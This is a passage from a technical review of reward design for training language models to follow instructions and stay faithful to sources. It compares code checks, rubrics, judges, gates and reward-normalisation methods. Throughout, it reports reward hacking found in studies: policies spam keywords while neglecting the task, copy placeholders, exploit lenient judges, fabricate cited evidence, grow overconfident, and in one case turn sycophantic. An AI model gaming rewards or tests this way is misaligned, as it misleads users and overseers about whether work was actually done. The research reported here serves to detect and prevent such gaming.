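| Model | IFEval (types used in training) | IFBench (new types) |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 DPO, 8 billion parameters | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 |
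| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7 billion | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 |

The training clearly carried over, but the models still failed more than half of IFBench. The benchmark is also new only in its constraints, since it tests counting, copying and formatting, the same skills Pyatkin and colleagues chose the 29 extra constraint types to teach.

In their smaller experiments, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the lower range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range itself, and often better. Leaving all length constraints or all keyword constraints out of training lowered IFEval scores most, while leaving out letter-case constraints made almost no difference. Attaching up to five or six constraints to each training prompt also helped,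 although no test prompt has more than three.

The choice of algorithm mattered mainly for familiar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same Tülu model on the same prompts with GRPO and with DPO. GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7, but on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, the scores were 30.6 and 29.3.

IFBench scores have since risen a good deal. *STAIF* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model specifically to follow complex instructions and reports an average of 52.7%, compared with 46.4% for Gemini 2.5. In November 2026, *InfiX-V1* (2026) listed four recent open-weight models with scores of 59.9, 73.0, 73.6 and 73.7. Some of this rise may come from training on similar constraints, since Pyatkin and colleagues released their training constraints and code.

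High average compliance scores can also include rules that a model would have followed without being told. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 frontier models as coding agents, with 2,160 runs and about 40,000 verdicts on individual rules. All 12 followed rules less often when the rules went against their usual behaviour. Similarly, in training, if every response in a GRPO group meets a requirement by default, that requirement adds the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't affect which responses training reinforces.

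### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the task

In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts, the user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The response must also have at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted sections. In a longer version of the "Okay." problem, the trained model repeated the keywords in bold and never mentioned flowers.

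The decline in quality was general. When the researchers removed the constraints from the prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each response did the remaining task, it preferred the model from before training on both benchmarks. To correct this, they added a reward model trained on human preferences. If V is the reward from the code checks and S the reward model's score, the final reward is

F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7

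F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V, if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score.

| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Code checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Code checks and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward restored most of the lost quality but eliminated about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. Shorter training may partly explain the smaller gain, since this run lasted 1,100 steps and the researchers' runs typically lasted about 2,000.

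The formula also fixes only part of the problem, because keyword spam can still score higher than a good answer that is one word too long. With one constraint, V is 1 or 0. A response that meets the constraint and does the task well earns 2, one that meets the constraint but ignores the task earns 0.5, and one that does the task well but misses the constraint earns 0. The reward model, Tülu 3's, may also have been a poor choice, because it penalised mismatched prompts relatively weakly in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests.

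*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter gate. In a step called IntentCheck, a judge infers the user's goal and decides whether the response achieves it, without going through the individual constraints. The reward is 1 if the response passes IntentCheck and every individual check. Otherwise it is 0, so "Okay." and the keyword spam would both earn nothing.

An all-or-nothing reward gives no signal when every response to a prompt fails. The researchers therefore kept adding constraints to a prompt until a model could satisfy it only some of the time, and discarded prompts that never reached this range. With only 3,625 training prompts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 72.6% to 83.7% on IFEval. On FollowBench, a benchmark with open-ended constraints, the share of prompts with every constraint met rose from 52.0% to 56.1%. The model's average over 12 tests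 of general ability stayed at about 67%. Without the filter for overly hard prompts, the IFEval score was 79.1%.

Guo and colleagues used trap prompts to measure gaming directly. Each trap invites a particular shortcut. For example, one asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets and gives the word "title" in brackets as the example. A program records whether the model copies the placeholder instead of writing a title. Other traps detect empty list items, section markers copied without content, and single letters repeated to reach a word count. The reward never includes the trap results, so the policy isn't rewarded for learning to avoid these traps in particular.

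When the reward came from code checks alone, the model took shortcuts on as many as 65.7% of the trap prompts. Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck reduced the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. A KL penalty did not prevent the shortcuts. One model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval while taking shortcuts on many of the trap prompts, so a high score on code-checked constraints is poor evidence that a model does what users ask. The trap prompts detect only the shortcuts that their designers thought of.

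### Reasoning training and instruction following

A model rewarded only for correct answers can get worse at following instructions about the form of the answer. To measure this, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three constraints that code can check, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. The best of the 23 reasoning models they tested met all the constraints on only 50.7% of problems.

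To test whether training was the cause, they trained four base models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. In a variant, they added 0.1 to the reward when the response included the markers that separate reasoning from the final answer. The table shows the share of MathIF problems on which each model met every constraint, and average accuracy on mathematics.

| Base model | Constraints met: before, after, after with marker reward | Mathematics: before, after, after with marker reward |
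|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 10.0%, 9.5%, 11.0% | 1.2%, 14.6%, 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16.0%, 10.5%, 14.5% | 13.6%, 28.4%, 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 9.3%, 8.3%, 7.6% | 18.9%, 24.9%, 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 9.8%, 7.9%, 7.9% | 20.7%, 32.6%, 32.7% |

Compliance fell in all four models, but only one of the drops is large, and one percentage point is only about four problems. The models also followed few constraints before this training. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that training for correctness doesn't improve compliance, and weaker evidence that it seriously reduces it. Training the models to imitate another model's long reasoning also lowered compliance in all four.

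Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. They tested this by inserting a reminder of the constraint at the end of the reasoning. For Qwen3-32B, the share of problems where it met every constraint rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share it answered correctly fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

Limiting the length of responses during training gave a better trade-off between compliance and accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model started with 17.1% compliance and 36.1% accuracy. Further training with a limit of 8,000 tokens raised accuracy to 39.8% but reduced compliance to 14.3%. A limit of 4,000 tokens raised accuracy to 40.0% and kept compliance at 16.9%. A limit of 1,000 tokens raised compliance to 19.1% but lowered accuracy by more than seven points.

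None of these training runs rewarded the model for meeting the user's constraints. When the reward does include them, the conflict looks much smaller. Guo and colleagues' method raised the IFEval score of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, from 83.2% to 85.4%, while its MATH-500 score hardly changed, going from 97.2% to 97.0%. Pyatkin and colleagues got their best IFBench scores, about 54, from base models trained to reason before answering, although this comparison also varied the starting model. Reasoning itself is evidently compatible with following instructions. It remains untested whether such training would close the gap on MathIF, where a model has to solve a problem and meet the constraints in the same response.

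### Checklists made from the prompt

Compliance with most instructions can't be checked by counting. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 130,000 ordinary requests people had made to chatbots. The paper compared two ways of writing a checklist. In the simpler one, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lists the requirements in the request. In the other, smaller models write responses of varying quality, and the large model then lists the ways a response could fail. The second method produced more specific items that each covered a single point, and models trained on its checklists did better.

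The large model also acted as judge, scoring each response on each item from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. Where a program could verify an item exactly, they averaged the program's result with the judge's. They then ranked pairs of responses by weighted score, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same model on pairs ranked by two released reward models, and on pairs ranked by the same judge without a checklist.

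| Source of the ranking | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 37.1 |

The first three benchmarks measure compliance with specific requirements, and AlpacaEval measures overall preference. Only the checklist improved all four, though it made almost no difference on IFEval, and the Skywork reward model did considerably better than the checklist on AlpacaEval. The comparison with the plain judge is the most informative because both methods used the same large model. Asking that model about separate requirements made its rankings more useful. Similarly, when Guo and colleagues replaced their judge's list of questions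 with a single question, the IFEval score fell from 83.7% to 79.5%.

A single question can fail to catch a bad response. In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" and one of the responses was a jumble of several languages and stray symbols. The judge with a checklist gave it 0 out of 100, while the judge without one gave it 100, as did the program that checked whether the text was Spanish.

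The largest gain on FollowBench was for content constraints, which narrow what an answer has to address, for example by asking how inflation might affect an interest rate decision. Compliance with these constraints rose from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training on the Skywork rankings reduced it to 52.8%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists push a model to attend to the whole instruction.

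The judging took about four days on eight H100 processors. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by 55% but made the results somewhat less consistent. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, avoid most of this computation by training small add-ons to a reward model that estimate accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity in one pass. Their method ranked responses 17 to 21 times faster than a judge that writes out its assessments. They haven't used it to train a policy, and it uses the same five criteria for every prompt.

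### Rubrics for expert questions

Prompt-specific criteria seem to matter. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied them to about 20,000 questions in medicine and another 20,000 in science. For each question, a strong model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, which it labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. GPT-4o-mini then judged the responses, and its judgments supplied the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO.

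These rubrics go beyond the instructions in the prompt. A user who asks about a headache may not mention warning signs, but a medical rubric can require the answer to list them. The reward then measures whether the answer serves the question, not just whether it follows instructions.

In one experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others.

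| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement over the plain rating came from having a reference answer, and the rubric added about four points more. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues also compared adding up the scores for each criterion by formula with showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating. The single rating worked slightly better, but a developer can't see which criteria it depended on.

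GPT-4o-mini judged both the training responses and the tests in the main comparison, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. Stronger evidence comes from a set of multiple-choice science questions, which can be graded without a judge's opinion. The method beat the plain rating there too, by up to 7% in relative terms. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining rubric rewards for open questions with checked answers for closed ones did better than using either alone.

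### Judges that give credit too easily

A policy can exploit errors in a judge as well as errors in a program. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the known tricks, and deliberately plants biases in a judge to study how policies learn to exploit them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on medical and science questions. They trained the same model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the judge had newly marked as met and counted how many a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected.

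| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | between 15% and 21% | between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the policy seemed by the end to be learning mostly how to get undeserved credit. The judge's most common mistake, in a third of cases, was to accept a response that met only part of a compound criterion. In the example of the note to Priya, a single criterion about thanking her and mentioning the key would invite this mistake, which is a good reason to keep the two requirements separate. In other cases, the judge credited something the response only implied, or accepted a response that was on topic but never made the required point.

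A stronger judge costs more, so researchers have looked for cheaper defences. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. The same remaining criteria apply to all responses to a prompt, so the scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only some of the time. If a rubric contains three versions of the same criterion, dropping each independently with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time, so the researchers also tested dropping similar criteria together.

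They graded an 8-billion-parameter model's answers with a stronger judge throughout training. On science questions, the model's score without dropout peaked at 67.5%, then averaged 50.4% over the last third of the run. Dropping half the criteria raised that late average to 57.4%. Dropout therefore slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and stopping near the peak would have produced a better model than either full run. Finding the peak normally requires the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much.

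Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find the point where a panel's scores peak without using a panel. They show the policy the rubric, collect the responses it writes, and measure how much less probable those responses are when the policy sees only the prompt. As long as this gap is shrinking, the policy is learning to do what the rubric requires without seeing it. In all four of their training runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it stopped shrinking at about the point where those scores peaked.

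### Rubrics that reward adding more

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the frontier panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

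The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, disclaimer or heading, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalised errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are correlations, and they did not train on a rebalanced rubric to test the cause.

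The imbalance is hard to avoid because it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. Viswanathan and colleagues had a related problem in early trials, when models sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. They added the same maximum-weight item to every checklist. It requires the response to address the request directly, leave out off-topic material, and suit its context. For the note to Priya, this item would be a fifth requirement, which no user would think to write down.

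## Combining several rewards

Nearly every faithfulness reward can be satisfied with a shortcut. Policies have repeated the question, copied the source, avoided mentioning their character, and restated safe facts. Developers therefore usually combine a faithfulness score with others that measure whether the response is useful. The formula for combining them determines which of these shortcuts still get a high reward.

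### Sums, gates and floors

Let r be a score for something the developer wants, such as cheerfulness or a correct answer, and let f be a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. The main ways to join them are

weighted sum: R = r + w · f

gate: R = r if f is at least t, otherwise 0

floor: maximise the average of r while keeping the average of f at or above c

A weighted sum is the easiest way to combine rewards and adjust them, but the model can earn each part regardless of how it does on the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the example of an agent that earns points for citing evidence and for efficiency whether or not its answer is right. These points are often easier to earn than the one for correctness, so the model collects them and neglects correctness.

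The funeral story shows what the weight can and can't do. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy for cheerfulness cuts to a wedding 72% of the time. Suppose the opening also says that the mourners stayed at the graveside until dark, so a wedding that afternoon would contradict it, and that a penalty is subtracted from the reward when a detector finds a contradiction. The table shows how often the optimal policy then cuts to the wedding.

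| Reward | Detector catches every wedding | Detector misses half |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerfulness only | 72% | 72% |
| Penalty of 1 | 26% | 59% |
| Penalty of 4 | 0.09% | 56% |
| Gate (no cheerfulness reward if detected) | under 0.01% | 56% |

A penalty of 4 lowers the wedding's reward from 6 to 2, which has the same effect as capping cheerfulness at 2. But a penalty of any size affects only the texts that the detector flags. The half it misses might be weddings that follow a section break and involve new characters, since these contradict nothing in the opening. They keep their reward of 6 and replace the weddings that the detector catches. Even if the detector missed only one wedding in a hundred, weddings would make up 2.6% of the stories at a penalty of 4, thirty times the share with a perfect detector. Increasing the penalty can't fix this, and it further lowers the reward of every text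 flagged by mistake.

A gate also misses contradictions it doesn't check for, but it prevents the policy from making up for a detected contradiction with extra cheerfulness. Taking the lowest of several pass-or-fail scores has the same effect. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) does this with checks on format, length and variety, so a reply that fails any of them earns nothing. A reply that passed all three but contradicted its character would still earn full reward.

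Multiplying r by f is a softer version. A wedding with a faithfulness score of 0.5 would still earn 3, more than a fully faithful consolation scene does. Multiplication also requires nonnegative scores, since two negative scores would produce a positive reward.

With a floor, the developer chooses an acceptable level of faithfulness and training finds the weight. The usual method, Lagrangian relaxation, trains on r + λf and keeps adjusting λ:

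λ ← max( 0, λ + step size × (c − average f) )

λ rises when faithfulness is below the floor, giving faithfulness more weight, and falls when it is above. In the funeral example, limiting weddings to 1% of stories requires a λ of about 2.8 at β = 0.5 and about 3.4 at β = 0.25. If a developer fixed the penalty at 2.8 and later halved β, weddings would return to 11% of stories, whereas a floor would raise the penalty automatically. The floor still depends on the detector. If the detector missed half the weddings, the measured rate would meet the 1% limit while more than half the stories ended in a wedding.

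A floor on the average also allows some bad responses as long as the others are good. This may be acceptable for stories, but a developer of medical software would probably prefer a gate on each response.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes constrained PPO, a 2023 method that uses constraints to stop a reward from rising too far. The developer first trains a policy on the reward without a KL penalty and notes the reward score at which a more trusted measure of quality stops improving. The developer then trains a new policy to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the reference model. With an entailment reward, such a target could stop training before the summaries became too short to be useful. Finding the target requires an extra training run and a measure of quality that the developer trusts more than the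 reward.

### From fixed weights to weights that change

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) influenced how developers combine scores. It trained separate reward models for different faults in long answers. One detected irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases, another detected factual errors in each sentence, and a third scored the completeness of the whole answer. PPO training multiplied each score by a fixed weight and applied it at the end of the passage it covered. Raising the weight of the relevance reward made the answers shorter.

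ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, lets the weights depend on the prompt. It predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and safety, and a small network reads the prompt and decides how much each rating counts:

R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · rᵢ(x, y), where the weights gᵢ(x) add up to 1

Safety can then get more weight for a question about mixing household chemicals than for a request for a poem. The designers also subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from the other ratings so that long answers wouldn't score well just for being long.

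Later work has extended both ideas, with rewards for single reasoning steps and rubrics written for each prompt. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a model to grade responses, learns the reward weights during training. Its formatting reward stopped improving after about 50 steps, while its rewards for correctness, discussion quality and efficiency were still changing, so weights that suited the start of training didn't suit the rest.

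### A gate on medical answers

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, provide the best evidence for a gate. Their model answers medical questions by searching clinical guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts. It then writes a summary of the evidence, with a citation for each claim, and a final answer. The ideal objective would be a constraint, under which the model answers as accurately as possible while the cited documents support every claim. Since they could not optimise this directly, they used

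R = r_acc · [1 if r_faith > 0, otherwise 0] + 0.5 · r_faith + 0.2 · r_valid + 0.1 · r_concise

Here r_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An entailment classifier scores each claim against the documents it cites, and r_faith is the average score if every claim scores above 0.7 and −0.5 otherwise. The other terms reward relevant search results and penalise the number of searches, because a model that cites many documents for every claim is more likely to include one that seems to support it.

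The next table leaves out the two search terms and assumes that supported claims score 0.9 on average.

| Answer | Reward with the gate | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right, every claim supported | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Wrong, every claim supported | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Right, one claim unsupported | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong, one claim unsupported | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The gate makes a wrong answer with sound evidence score higher than a right answer with an unsupported claim. Without it, the right answer scores higher, so a model that knows the answer from memory can invent some of its evidence and still score well.

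The researchers first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on examples they had filtered for correctness and faithfulness, then trained it with GRPO. They repeated the main experiment at 14 billion parameters. Accuracy is the average over four sets of medical questions. A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if GPT-5.5 judges that none of the cited documents support it.

| Training | Accuracy, 7B | Fabricated claims, 7B | Accuracy, 14B | Fabricated claims, 14B |
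|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 73.5% | 15.2% |
| Outcome-only reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 77.8% | 30.5% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 78.4% | 4.3% |
| Full reward without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Full reward without the gate or r_faith | 74.8% | 28.5% | not tested | not tested |

Outcome-only training nearly doubled the rate of fabricated claims at both model sizes, while the full reward cut it to less than a third of its starting level with no loss of accuracy. The gate accounts for only part of this reduction, since a plain weighted sum with the same faithfulness score brought fabrication down to 12.8%, and adding the gate lowered it to 4.7%.

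"Fabricated" here includes true claims that the model produced from memory without citing a source. But unsupported claims can also be dangerously wrong. In one example, both versions of the model correctly recommended a drug for a patient with diabetes and heart disease, but the outcome-only version added from memory that the drug reduced major cardiovascular events by 38%. The trial had found a 14% reduction in these events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

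The judge was separate from the classifier that supplied the reward. Two physicians also checked 300 claims, in a sample weighted towards suspected fabrications. They found a similar gap, with 29.9% of claims unsupported for the outcome-only model and 5.2% for the full model.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with documents for other questions, the gated model's accuracy fell to 58.5%, while the outcome-only model's fell only to 69.4%. They reasonably present this as proof that the gated model uses its evidence. However, a user with a poor search engine would get more right answers from the outcome-only model, which makes up its justifications. Raising the weight on faithfulness from 0.5 to 1.0 improved coverage of the evidence that physicians considered important, but it lowered accuracy by about one point and made the model hedge.

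Like other all-or-nothing rewards, a gate works only if the starting model sometimes passes it. If a summary has five claims and each has an independent 16.5% chance of being unsupported, about 41% of summaries pass, and a group of eight almost always includes at least one that passes. If that chance were 50%, only 3% of summaries would pass, and nearly four in five groups would have no passing summary. The model would learn nothing about correctness or faithfulness from those groups. The fine-tuning on faithful examples was therefore probably important to the result.

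Other evidence for gates is weaker. Yu and colleagues' gated reward, for example, did no better than a plain average on some measures.

### When faithfulness and correctness conflict

In *MedAgent-R1*, even the ungated sum improved both accuracy and faithfulness, but this doesn't always happen. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. This is different from faithfulness to the prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence about it, but the rewards are difficult to combine for the same reason.

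They cut a model's reasoning off at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and had three listener models finish each version. The faithfulness reward is the number of these nine attempts that reach the original model's answer, whether or not the answer is right. The combined reward adds 3 for a correct answer:

R = (matching answers, from 0 to 9) + 3 · [1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0]

They also tested faithfulness by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a user's guess at the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the model acknowledged the hint. The table shows averages over four sets of reasoning problems.

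| Training | Qwen3-14B: accuracy, hint acknowledged | Phi-4: accuracy, hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3%, 65.9% | 51.5%, 56.7% |
| Faithfulness reward only | 48.1%, 69.9% | 49.3%, 60.4% |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0%, 63.6% | 54.6%, 55.3% |
| Sum of both | 49.8%, 63.7% | 50.6%, 56.3% |
| Separate training for each (REMUL) | 53.0%, 68.4% | 53.0%, 59.2% |

Training on either the faithfulness reward or the correctness reward alone improved the measure it targeted and worsened the other. Training on the sum of the two left both models slightly worse on both measures than they had been before training. During that training, the faithfulness part of the summed reward rose slowly while the correctness part stalled.

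Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two signals conflict. The weights in the formula may also be to blame, because faithfulness can contribute up to nine points and correctness only three. Their solution, REMUL, avoids choosing weights. They first train on the faithfulness reward alone, then fine-tune a small set of additional parameters on correct answers, without training on the text of the reasoning. This kept most of both gains. A developer could try the same approach with prompt faithfulness wherever example answers are available.

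A gate can also fail. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied whether the reasoning of a model that answers questions about images agrees with its answers. In training, they gave credit for a correct answer only if a judge found that the reasoning led to it. Used alone, this gated reward kept the reasoning and the answers consistent, which ordinary training on correct answers had not done.

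Training became unstable and often collapsed when it combined this reward with data meant to make the model harder to mislead. In that data, 40% of the examples had an added caption or the beginning of a line of reasoning, which was right half the time. In one test, the image shows carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, but the caption says they are celery sticks. The model trained with the gate repeated the caption and answered "celery sticks", while the model trained on the same data without the gate described the picture itself and answered "carrot sticks".

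Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gate increased the incentive to copy captions. Repeating a correct caption produces a correct answer and matching reasoning, so it earns full reward with little risk. A model that works out the answer independently can lose the reward through a reasoning error. Zhao and colleagues describe these runs as early attempts and their explanation as a hypothesis. But it resembles what happens with summaries, where copying the source is the safest way to pass a check for support.

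### How normalisation can hide a reward

When developers use several rewards with GRPO, they usually add them up before the algorithm normalises them within each group of responses. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows that this can erase differences between reward totals. Suppose a policy writes four responses, and one is both correct and faithful while the rest are neither. The totals are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the best response gets an advantage of +1.73. If that response had been correct but unfaithful, the totals would have been 1, 0, 0 and 0, but its advantage would still have been +1.73, so training would have reinforced it just as strongly.

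Rewards on different scales cause a further problem. *Decomposer* (2026), which applies GDPO to a model that turns music into programs, notes that a reward with high variance can dominate the total even when the designer has given the others substantial weights. GDPO prevents this by normalising each reward within the group before adding them:

A = (r₁ − mean of r₁) / (std of r₁) + (r₂ − mean of r₂) / (std of r₂)

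A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. In the next table, a reward model rates four responses for quality from 0 to 10, and a classifier gives each a 1 or a 0 for faithfulness. The table shows the advantages before the final rescaling.

| Response | Quality | Faithful | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
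| A | 8 | 0 | +1.17 | −0.39 |
| B | 6 | 1 | +0.65 | +1.02 |
| C | 4 | 1 | −0.39 | +0.13 |
| D | 2 | 1 | −1.43 | −0.76 |

Training reinforces the unfaithful response most when the rewards are summed as usual, but discourages it and favours the best faithful one when each reward is normalised separately.

If two of three responses satisfy only one reward and the third satisfies only the other, GDPO's normalised rewards are exact opposites and still cancel to zero under equal weights, although Liu and colleagues write that the method would preserve the difference between these responses. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. If four faithful summaries get entailment scores between 0.97 and 0.98, GDPO makes these tiny differences count as much as a large difference in quality.

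In tests on calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting over five runs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The gains at 3 billion parameters were smaller. A version of GRPO that left out the division by the standard deviation never learned the required format. These experiments measured correct answers, format and length, so the case for using GDPO with faithfulness rewards still rests mainly on the arithmetic.

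### Deciding which reward comes first

Developers often try to set priorities by changing each reward's weight, but this works poorly when one reward is much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model quickly learned to keep its answers short. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, while cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

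They then gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. The table shows results on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

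The condition improved accuracy with both algorithms but led to more long answers. With it, changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect.

They advise making the easier reward depend on the harder one, which also fits the medical experiment. There, the model could often answer correctly from memory, but supporting every claim was harder, so it made sense to reward accuracy only when the evidence was sound. For summaries, faithfulness is usually easier because the model can achieve it by copying. A developer might do better to reward faithfulness only when the summary also covers the main points, though none of these studies tested this.

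### Side effects of adding or correcting a reward

A new reward can weaken those already in place. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed poor decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company explained in May 2025 that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

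OpenAI didn't publish the formula, but normalisation is one way this can happen. If the existing rewards have a combined standard deviation of 1 within a group and a developer adds an independent reward that varies just as much, the total has a standard deviation of about 1.41. GRPO divides by this larger number, so the existing rewards lose 29% of their influence even though their weights haven't changed. A new reward could dilute a faithfulness reward in the same way, although sycophancy and ignoring the prompt are different problems.

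Correcting a known fault in a reward can also create a new one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a reward model that tends to favour long answers, and subtracted a length penalty:

R = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

They used values of 0, 4 and 8 for λ, with four runs for each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
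|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to favour confident text. When the policy could no longer raise its score by writing more, it could still raise it by sounding more confident.

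Reward models have many other biases that training can exploit. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that they still had biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and newly discovered preferences for the styles of particular models and for answers in a certain order.

Rewards meant to improve faithfulness have also pushed policies towards very short summaries in Roit and colleagues' experiments and towards refusals in Pham and colleagues'. In both cases the reward itself favoured the shortcut, even though no biased reward model was involved.

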